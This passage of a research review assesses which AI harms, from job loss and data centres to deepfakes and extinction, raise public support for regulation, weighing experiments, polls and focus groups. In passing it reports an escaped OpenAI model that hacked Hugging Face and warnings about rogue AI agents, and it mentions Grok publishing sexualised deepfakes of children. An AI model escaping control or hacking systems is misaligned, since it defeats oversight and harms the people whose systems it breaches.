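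Timing may also matter. The chatbot Grok had published sexualised deepfake images, some of them of children. In the week when the scandal peaked, anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' open-ended comments. A trial in a month without such a scandal might have ranked the harms differently.

#### Do protests and petitions show the same pattern?

The essay sees support for the trial's findings in two real campaigns. A protest in London in February 2026 drew around 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data centre.

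This comparison is unfair to the extinction argument, because marching through London on a cold day takes far more effort than signing a petition. The march was also not only about extinction. PauseAI, which campaigns on existential risk, organised it with Pull the Plug, a newer group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer reported that the environment was among the most prominent concerns in the crowd, and that a group behind several data centre protests had backed the event. The turnout of 300 therefore includes people who came because of environmental harm, which the essay contrasts with extinction.

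A British petition is better evidence that environmental harm can mobilise people. Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* asked for a consultation on the centres' effects on wildlife, water, energy and local communities. Parliament's website published it on 26 October 2026. Within three days it had passed 10,000 signatures, the point at which the government must respond, and it later reached 28,882. Without a similar petition about extinction, though, we can't tell from the total which argument is stronger.

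### Why did jobs do better in one study than in the other?

The disagreement over jobs is smaller than it looks, because the two studies offered people different harms. Trippenbach and colleagues' American study did not include environmental harm, which won in the British trial. One of the strongest themes in the American study was children and AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner). By the essay's account, the British trial did not include that theme and covered relationships in general instead. Jobs came well ahead of extinction in both studies.

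If Americans had also seen three messages about data centres draining the local water supply, and those had beaten the messages about jobs, jobs would have come second in America too, without anyone changing their opinion of the jobs messages.

The outcome measured also differed, which is probably the most important reason jobs scored lower in Britain. Americans said which messages they found compelling, while the British index measured willingness to act. The American focus groups show how people could find a message about jobs compelling but be less willing to act on it, since those who blame themselves for falling behind have no obvious reason to campaign. Participants also talked about respect and being replaceable, and they worried about AI even though US unemployment was only 4.2%. They may not see a petition for safety testing as an answer to those worries.

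Differences between the countries are a weaker explanation. American living costs may well have helped the jobs messages, but Britons worry about jobs too. Opinium surveyed them between 16 and 29 April 2026 for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a study by the Policy Institute at King's College London. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, the survey found concern about jobs, particularly at entry level. More than half of people in every group supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, to pay for retraining. Two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. It is therefore unlikely that jobs scored only 58 because Britons were unworried about jobs or didn't want government action. People might act for a retraining tax but not for a general petition on AI.

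The test format matters more for extinction than for jobs. In a MaxDiff survey, a warning that AI could kill everyone may appear next to a warning about layoffs and seem far-fetched by contrast. The design that Social Change Lab proposed would avoid this contrast by having each group read about only one harm. Extinction came last under both methods, so the side-by-side format alone is unlikely to explain its low score in America. Both studies predate the public warnings about rogue AI agents in autumn 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

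### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thoughts of death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they can't connect an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. The researchers took these explanations from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI, but their results allow a rough check.

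#### Avoiding thoughts of death

The first idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and that people defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and by playing down or rejecting the information. On this account, the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then triggers these defences, so they dismiss it.

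If that were the main cause, other messages about death should also have done badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which kill people in enormous numbers, ranked in the middle. They did best among the oldest people, who are presumably used to thinking about death. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to Adam Raine and to Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide. News of Raine's death made people search for more information rather than look away.

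A defender of the theory could reply that it concerns one's own death, not the death of a stranger's child. That would explain the interest in Raine but not the weapons result, because a nuclear or biological attack could kill the reader too.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty, which is that the television film *The Day After* (1983) depicted nuclear war and influenced both public opinion and policy. They answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, since people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of European and Asian cities. That is reasonable, but it means that a message about mass death can work if people can connect it with experience. The lack of such a connection then explains why a message fails, and the fear of death adds little to the explanation.

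#### Misjudging exponential growth

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose an AI system's abilities double every six months. After five years they have doubled ten times and are 1,024 times as great. Someone who expects the first six months' gain to repeat ten times, without compounding, would predict abilities only 11 times as great. Experiments have found this error even among highly educated people who know about it. It could make a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, feel unrealistic.

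The bias is well established, but its role here is doubtful. It would make people think that danger is further away than it is, so it should weaken arguments about how little time remains. But a test message can say in one sentence that AI may escape control, without requiring the reader to calculate anything. Mass unemployment also depends on AI improving quickly, so the bias should have hurt the jobs messages to some extent too. And the AP-NORC poll found that most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Researchers could easily test the bias's role directly by giving people a few growth problems and checking whether those who solve them rate extinction messages more highly.

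#### Having no personal reference

The remaining explanation is based on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has experienced machines taking over the world. Trippenbach and colleagues add the availability heuristic, which is people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. People can recall a widely reported suicide, but they have no example of human extinction to recall.

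This explanation fits the results badly if it is taken narrowly, as a claim about people's own lives. People aged 65 and over responded most to messages about jobs, although most are retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. In the British trial, concern for others helped lead to action.

The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey supports the same conclusion. Participants saw 15 pairs of opposed statements and marked where they stood between the two statements in each pair. The researchers combined related answers into fewer dimensions, used a statistical model to sort people into 20 groups, and picked out five that worried about AI and tended to take civic action. Two of these five had quite different concerns.

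- "Tech-Positive Urbanites" were twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job, and they joined protests much more often than average.
- "World Guardians" felt that their own jobs were fairly safe. They worried about future generations, AI decisions in war (57%) and AI decisions in politics (54%), and they also voted and signed petitions at high rates.

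The researchers chose these groups partly for their political activity, so the survey cannot show that their worries caused it. But the second group shows that politically active people can worry about AI without feeling personally threatened by it.

The broader idea that people respond to a harm when they can picture anyone suffering from it, not just themselves, is more convincing. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Some versions followed an individual victim and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, and the researchers recommend vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim.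 As the chemical weapons example shows, a writer can give even a catastrophic risk a named victim, but this is harder for extinction, which would kill everyone.

Vivid messages can still do poorly. The line about the AI therapist told a personal story but was one of the weakest messages in the American test. A single sentence may be too short to make readers care about the speaker, or they may have found the complaint odd.

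#### Explanations that the researchers did not test

Some people may reject the extinction argument because they don't believe it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, an analysis of responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement, suggests that comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics could provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about those other dangers or because they find the comparison implausible. The analysis doesn't claim that its data prove this, and people who reject the comparison might still support action to reduce the risk. Disbelief would explain why weapons of mass destruction scored better than extinction, since few people doubt that such weapons exist.

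Others may believe the warning but feel powerless. The essay on the British trial argues that people are moved by harms that are specific, local, immediate and "fightable". A data centre needs planning permission, and neighbours can attend the planning meeting. People who lose their jobs to AI have no such meeting, and the American focus groups saw job loss as a private problem. An ordinary person can do even less about extinction. This explanation fits the British ranking of environment, jobs and extinction better than the others do, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits a ranking after seeing it.

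The low score could have several of these causes at once, because a typical extinction message differs from a typical jobs message in all these respects. To separate the causes, researchers would need to test extinction messages that differ in only one feature. Two versions could differ in whether they mention human deaths or only a permanent loss of control. Another two could give the same warning, with only one adding a bill and a representative to contact. If the version with the bill did much better, campaigners would have reason to think that the lack of a specific action had hurt the argument's score, and that the subject itself was less of an obstacle than last place suggests.

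## What do tests of single everyday harms show about jobs, children, deepfakes, scams and the environment?

Warnings about job loss, energy use and election deepfakes have each raised support for government action in randomised experiments. The largest measured gain was in support for a drastic rule, a temporary stop to the development of powerful AI. Among Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in election campaigns, 38% wanted this, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. The evidence on scams and children's safety is weaker because the best tests measured whether a message helped a political candidate, not whether it raised support for a rule.

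The results of these experiments are hard to compare with each other, since each study asked about a different policy.

### Jobs: an advertisement that wins votes

Blue Rose Research's March 2026 report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, combines polls about jobs with tests of political videos. The firm tests how messages affect support for Democrats.

Its poll of 6,594 people on 11 March found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. Asked what the government should put first, 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and 20% chose incentives for those companies to keep innovating, even if that eliminates jobs. Trump voters also preferred helping workers, by 50% to 24%. To protect people from job losses, 54% wanted the government to create well-paid jobs, 17% wanted it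 to pay people an income and 15% wanted it not to intervene.

One pair of answers suggests that the worry figures shouldn't be taken literally. While 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, only 52% were concerned about losing a job in that time for any reason. Since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, some people were probably expressing a feeling about AI rather than estimating their own risk.

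The video tests covered more than 1,000 social media clips between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that Blue Rose Research classed as "AI-specific populism" increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The report charts the individual videos but gives no average gain. Its example script opens, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." The script then accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits, and proposes an "American Stability Plan". Under the plan, anyone who loses a job to AI would get a new one, with income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it.

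The script contains a forecast, a villain and a large welfare programme, so even a big swing to the Democrats would not show that fear of job loss caused it. The swing would not show a change in policy support either. Someone who already wanted to tax AI companies might decide to vote Democratic after seeing the video, which would count as a success even though their opinion of the tax had not changed. The plan also contains no rules about how companies build, test or release AI.

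#### Is the report propaganda?

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the technology policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls the report a Democratic Party messaging document. Some of its objections hold up better than others when checked against the report.

ITIF is right that the video tests use a partisan measure, and right to object to the 75% figure. Blue Rose names no source for the projection. ITIF says mainstream research produces estimates nowhere near 75%. It cites none of that research, but the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the forecast. A campaigner would gain little by copying the line, because Blue Rose tested whole videos and has not shown that the number itself persuaded people.

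ITIF also has a point that the question about workers and technology companies was a false choice, because people could not say they wanted both help for workers and incentives for innovation. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would accept lower profits or slower innovation in return for protection.

The charge of priming is much weaker. ITIF argues that Blue Rose introduced the idea of a "rigged" economy to respondents before measuring their views. But the question about a rigged economy comes from a December 2025 survey, and the questions about jobs come from the March 2026 survey. The slides present the two topics one after the other, but that isn't evidence that respondents saw them in that order.

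ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying a balanced result beneath an alarming one. Blue Rose found that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic, and that 69% think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide. That slide also shows that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society while 39% were pessimistic, which ITIF leaves out.

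### Does a warning about jobs raise support for rules?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. Each person read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote AI. The third combined the two.

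In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a net shift of nearly a fifth of the people who would otherwise not have wanted intervention. The effect would probably be smaller outside a survey, because participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before continuing.

"Intervene" is a vague word, and the results for particular policies were less clear. All three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education, and by similar amounts. Since the optimistic statement had about as much effect as the pessimistic one, fear of job loss is unlikely to be the reason, and simply thinking about AI may be enough to raise support. The exception was a tax on firms that use robots, which readers of the pessimistic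 statement favoured more than readers of the optimistic one.

Participants could also sign three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. The optimistic and mixed statements lowered overall willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. But the pessimistic statement, a plain warning about jobs, had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of the petitions. Every statement ended with a politician's promise to act, which may have made a petition seem less necessary. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but around 3% did.

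In a follow-up about two months later, the groups' policy preferences no longer differed. Only 2,991 people took part, so the follow-up could have missed an effect of two or three points, but it would probably have detected the 6.7-point gain if that had lasted in full. A single warning about jobs may therefore be more useful to a campaign shortly before a vote in parliament than as a way to change opinion permanently.

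#### Rules, welfare or retraining?

Experiments give less support than surveys do to the idea that people who fear for their jobs want insurance, such as higher unemployment benefits. Political scientists long expected this response, which Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, call the risk-insurance framework. Most surveys they reviewed found that people at greater risk from technology were keener on benefits or redistribution, but people whose jobs are at risk also differ from others in many other ways.

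Haslberger's team describes an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risk increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. In a separate series of studies, Zhang changed people's beliefs about the risk of automation without changing their policy preferences. Battiston and colleagues describe a test in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and an automation tax but not for classic redistribution.

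In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave some people news about technology's effect on routine work and others news about its effect on white-collar work. They predicted that people would favour regulation most when the news concerned their own kind of job. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the predicted way, perhaps because they could more easily see how the news applied to them.

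Using AI can have the opposite effect. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 British adults of working age three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group was no more afraid of losing work and was less likely to support government limits on AI, but more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers suggest that people found the tool useful but worried about its effect on others. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, when most people had never used such a tool, so the results may not apply to people who avoid AI. They also may not apply to today's much more capable systems.

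Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* describes a study in which Beatrice Magistro and colleagues showed 6,000 people scenarios of AI adoption or of companies moving work abroad, then asked about a list of possible policies. Retraining was the most popular across parties, followed by regulatory oversight and a wider safety net. People who expected AI to replace workers rather than help them leaned towards robot taxes and limits on immigration.

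This is consistent with the experiments in which job threats raised support for restrictions. Retraining can be the most popular policy before anyone hears a warning, and the warning can still add more support to a rule that started with less. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a review of research on citizens' preferences, also fits this reading, since it concludes that technological risk creates demand for regulating and slowing AI as well as for compensation.

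A threat to jobs can create demand for AI rules, though the effect is usually modest and varies by audience. People don't have to become more worried about their own jobs for this to happen. In the three-country experiment, the statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs, yet the pessimistic statement still raised demand for intervention. The rules are mostly about work, such as taxing automation or slowing its spread, so a campaigner who wants compulsory safety testing would have to explain how testing would protect jobs.

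*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, may provide better evidence. Participants watch different videos about AI, and the experiment measures their support for AI regulation and for redistribution separately, so it could show which policy gains more support from the same message.

### The environment: a small gain for environmental rules

For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI uses huge amounts of electricity, and that building it into every Google search would use as much power each year as Ireland does. Others read that AI could cut energy use and emissions in buildings. The researchers credited each text to either a scientist or a news outlet, and a control group read nothing.

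Participants then placed themselves on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows the change compared with the control group.

| Outcome | After the negative text | After the positive text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |

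The negative text changed beliefs far more than it changed support for regulation. Average support in the control group was already 41.65, or about 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. The negative text raised it to about 73.5 on that scale. This gain of 2.7 points is small but respectable for a short text, since it is close to the largest gain in policy support in the 63-country climate experiment.

This result is not very secure. Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The version credited to a scientist had a larger effect (7.6 points), but the choice of messenger made little difference across the experiment.

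The negative text also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although it never mentioned danger to humanity. But the regulation questions were about the environment, so the experiment can't show whether that wider pessimism would raise support for safety rules.

The text was about national electricity use and the climate, whereas people living near a data centre may care more about their bills. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that when people compared two effects at a time, they chose higher utility costs as the more worrying one in 64% of the comparisons that included it, more often than any other concern. They chose air pollution in 51%. If a data centre near them ran mainly on wind or solar power, 53% would support it, compared with 31% if it ran on coal or gas. Many objectors might therefore accept data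 centres if companies had to run them mainly on wind or solar power.

The same research tested messages for candidates for governor, and two about data centres and local costs each raised "support" by only 0.6 points. The slides don't define support, but it probably means support for a Democratic candidate, since the messages describe what a candidate would do and Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) measured movement towards a Democratic candidate. This weak score is compatible with the British trial in which environmental harm increased willingness to act the most, because a voter may sign a petition against a local data centre but see no reason to change parties over it. One of the messages also attacked Donald Trump and his billionaire donors, so its score reflects more than opinions about electricity.

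### Deepfakes and scams

The best experiment on deepfakes measured support for a rule much broader than a ban on fake videos. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) surveyed 1,985 Americans in June 2024. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, a second about campaigns using it to run their operations, and a third about campaigns using it to reach voters. A control group read nothing.

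All four groups then said whether the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and remain forbidden for the time being. The text about deception raised agreement from 29% to 38%. With 497 people in each of the two groups, the margin of error on that nine-point gap is about six points, so the true gain could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 15 points. Readers of that text also showed more support for strict oversight of AI in elections and for putting safety before innovation. They felt less in control of their own lives, which may help explain why a warning about elections affected their view of AI as a whole.

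Jungherr and colleagues ran another experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, in which they blamed the deception on one party or the other. Information about deception again raised support for a halt, and among Democrats the increase was significant whichever party was blamed. In the control groups, 39% of Republicans favoured a halt, compared with 28% of Democrats. Participants did not rate the blamed party less favourably. Support for a rule can therefore rise without changing support for a party, which is a good reason not to use votes to measure policy support.

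The effect may have been so large partly because a halt, unlike general safeguards, started with little support. Deepfakes alone may not explain the effect, because the text also covered other deception, such as misleading automated phone calls and fake grassroots campaigns. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 76% of people were worried about fake grassroots campaigns on social media and 72% about deepfakes. The researchers didn't ask again later, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted longer than the one from the jobs statement.

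The evidence on scams comes from the tests for governors' races. One message said that AI-generated scams, fake voices and deepfake videos were already tricking families, older people and small businesses, and called for safeguards, labels and accountability. It raised support by 1.7 points, putting it at the 92nd percentile. Only a message about keeping people in charge of decisions on healthcare, job applications and legal rights raised support more, by 1.9 points.

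These results suggest that scams are a good subject for a candidate, but they don't show whether the message increased support for labelling AI-made video. Polls about how much people worry about scams don't show this either.

### Children's safety

The governors' message about children proposed age checks, time limits, a ban on companion chatbots for children and safety requirements in a single national standard. It raised support by 1.3 points, the same as a message about protecting artists and writers from AI companies that copy their work.

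The message about scams did only 0.4 points better, too small a gap to rank the two. If support stood near 50%, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 245,000 people per message to detect that gap reliably. Blue Rose Research gives no sample size for these tests, but its test of messages on petrol prices spread 5,474 people over 21 messages. Adjusting for how people voted before would reduce the number needed, though probably not to near the size of the petrol test.

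Children's safety scored highly in the polls and rankings, but they didn't test whether a warning raises support for age checks or for a ban on companion chatbots. A parent horrified by a story about a chatbot may still object to giving a company proof of age. We can't tell from the 1.3 points how common that reaction is, because people were responding to a candidate with a package of promises.

| Harm | Best available test | Outcome measured | Size of effect |
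|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Battiston and colleagues | Share who want politicians to intervene on AI and automation | +6.7 points, with no difference detected about two months later |
| Job loss, as an election issue | Blue Rose Research | Support for Democrats | Larger than for other topics, no average stated |
| Environmental harm | Brodeur and colleagues | Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 to +100 | +5.4 |
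| Deepfakes, together with other election deception | Jungherr and colleagues | Share who want to stop the development and use of powerful AI for now | +9 points |
| Scams, together with deepfakes | Blue Rose Research | "Support", apparently for a candidate for governor | +1.7 points |
| Harm to children | Blue Rose Research | "Support", apparently for a candidate for governor | +1.3 points |

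## Do extinction and loss-of-control arguments raise support for regulation?

Extinction and loss-of-control arguments probably raise support for regulation. Extinction was the weakest theme in the side-by-side test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but a message that persuades less than others can still persuade more than no message. The best evidence is a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans, in which three articles about catastrophic risk all raised support for regulating AI. Most other studies either had no control group or asked only how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Three larger experiments described by the University of Zurich showed some people headlines about catastrophe, but they were designed to test whether such warnings distract from present harms.

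### Fearful and hopeful warnings

Johanna Roniger ran the experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford a few years ago. She randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three articles. Each article explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article dealt only with these risks. The hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

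Participants then answered two policy questions that followed the wording of 2023 polls. One asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The other asked about a six-month pause on some AI development.

Readers of all three articles supported the agency significantly more than the control group did. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 300 people, and the smallest gap that the experiment could reliably detect was about

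2.8 × √(2 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations,

where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. A smaller advantage for hope could be real and still go undetected. Campaigners can conclude that a hopeful warning did at least roughly as well as a frightening one, but not that it did better.

The articles ranked differently on support for the pause, which the fearful article raised the most. That article also changed people's ratings of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the risk of extinction "extremely high," compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low."

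The hopeful article did well on regulation even though it frightened people less, and people who felt more fear were more likely to support the agency. Its readers found it more credible and were more inclined to think that regulation would work, and Roniger's analysis suggests that these two beliefs at least partly explain its result. Support for the pause was higher among people who felt more afraid and lower among those who felt more hopeful. This difference makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure, which they want when they are alarmed, but think an agency is worth having only if it can do its job.

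The explanation is less certain than the main result because Roniger could not randomly assign people's feelings or beliefs. Someone who already liked the idea of an agency may have been more willing to believe it would work. The study also used only one article of each kind, and Roniger acknowledges that they differed in more than emotional tone. A better test would give two groups the same warning, but give one group an extra paragraph on how the proposed rule would prevent the disaster.

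The experiment provides little evidence about mobilisation. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. The differences were small, and nobody checked whether these conversations took place.

### How large is the effect likely to be?

Two older experiments give a rough idea of how large the effect might be, although neither tested extinction by itself. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, from 2021, some Americans read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read it. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

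A longer text had a clearer effect in a May 2024 survey of 3,165 Americans. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, another read a similar article on its benefits, and the control group read only a short definition. The table shows the change compared with the control group on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | After the article on risks | After the article on benefits |
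|---|---|---|
| Support for developing AI further | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | No significant change |
| Agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | +0.31 | No significant change |

The article on risks reduced support for developing AI by the equivalent of 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but raised support for regulating it by only 3.5 points (0.21 on the original scale). A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference, since even people who like AI often want rules for it. In June 2026, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), so a warning about loss of control could persuade few additional people on that question.

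The article on risks also dealt with jobs, schools, health care and surveillance, so it was closer to a list of everyday harms than to a warning of extinction. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The risk group ended up with 877 people and the control group with 1,330. If the groups were the same size at the start, the risk group lost about a third of its members, and those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

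### How much do the arguments change what people believe?

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, 2024) suggests that a short argument only weakly raises people's estimates of extinction risk, the effect through which a warning might be expected to work. Grace and Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

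In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by only about 1.3 points, from about 24%. Even this small upward shift might be due to chance. If about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Some participants were probably reacting to being shown an argument at all, and others may have clicked without much thought. This is another reason not to treat ratings of a message as a measure of its effect.

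Noah Wilson's pilot study had no comparison group that read a decoy text. In the pilot, 100 people each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation, but nobody can tell how many would have reported a change after spending three minutes on an article about music. Twenty of the participants were also Wilson's friends and family, who had reason to be encouraging.

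Wilson nevertheless says the pilot confirms that such texts change opinion, citing a "medium" effect size of 0.228 for concern. That number can't support the conclusion, because it is Cohen's f, which here measures how far the average results for the four texts differed from one another. If all four had doubled people's concern, f would have been zero. Those differences were also not statistically significant. A story about gradual loss of control ranked first for both concern and support for regulation, but only 25 people read each text, so its lead could easily be chance.

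A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found larger changes in belief after a longer event. It compares the answers 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

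Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, the average rose by 12 points and nobody lowered their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

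These people had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, and about half of the 180 who attended are not in the comparison. Soares and Kestin both ran the event and wrote the study. Without a control group, they could not separate the effect of the arguments from any pressure to agree with a speaker who had just made his case. The larger shift among newcomers is plausible, since they had more to learn, but the survey had no question about whether they now favoured a particular law.

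The Harvard audience heard objections as well as arguments, which matters because campaigners seldom get to speak unopposed. In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, the page listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and only 7 raised it. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. At Harvard, Kestin put objections to Soares, who could answer them, and estimates still rose. The two audiences were too different for a proper comparison, but a gain measured with a one-sided text could shrink or reverse once people hear the other side.

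### Expert warnings and real incidents

Advocates often support the extinction argument by pointing to the experts who believe it. In the AI Impacts survey, this was the least effective argument at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk. The wording may be partly responsible. Participants read that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction, but the median participant had started at 11%, so someone who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so the last-place result could also be due to chance.

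In the first round of its 2026 dial tests, Engagious used a script that cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second round replaced the executives with the story of the escaped OpenAI model, which had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed believable.

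The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people stupid with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. The second round used new groups as well, so the improvement can't confidently be credited to the incident. The improvement was mainly in how plausible people found a catastrophe. Participants in the first round had already backed all six proposed rules, so a more believable warning could add little support.

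Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Her question is close to asking whether regulation can work, and Roniger's hopeful article seems to have reassured its readers on that point.

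### Why the link between fear and support is not proof

Surveys show a strong relationship between seeing AI as dangerous and wanting to restrict it. The clearest figures come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by averaging each respondent's ratings, from 1 to 7, of four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

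The researchers compared people who were alike in age, sex, education, income, politics, experience of AI and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. Each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI development and 0.59 more for banning advanced AI. In raw scores, someone who scored 1.62 points higher on perceived risk would score about 0.76 points higher on support for slowing development and 0.96 points higher on support for a ban. These are large differences for opinion research.

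The same figures could arise even if frightening people does not make them want a ban. Some people may dislike AI for other reasons, want it stopped, and rate it as dangerous because that fits their position. A third factor could also produce both answers. If half the population disliked rapid change of any kind and gave a 6 for risk and a 6 for a ban, while the other half welcomed change and gave a 3 for each, risk ratings and support for a ban would match perfectly. But a video that raised everyone's risk rating by a point without altering their feelings about change would not move support for a ban.

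Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which could also inflate the figures, because nearly all the questions on risk and policy asked people how far they agreed with a statement. One of the three questions about slowing AI was worded in the opposite direction, which offsets this tendency, but none of the three about bans was. That could partly explain why the figure for bans is higher. Bullock and colleagues checked for this sort of distortion and found it less of a concern, though they call the check suggestive, not definitive. They also say they could not test cause and effect with these data.

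The results are even weaker evidence for the extinction argument in particular, because three of the four risk statements don't mention extinction. A person could have a high risk score because they worry about scams and surveillance. Agreement with the extinction statement averaged 3.9, just below the middle of the scale, compared with 5.1 for the statement about harm to future generations.

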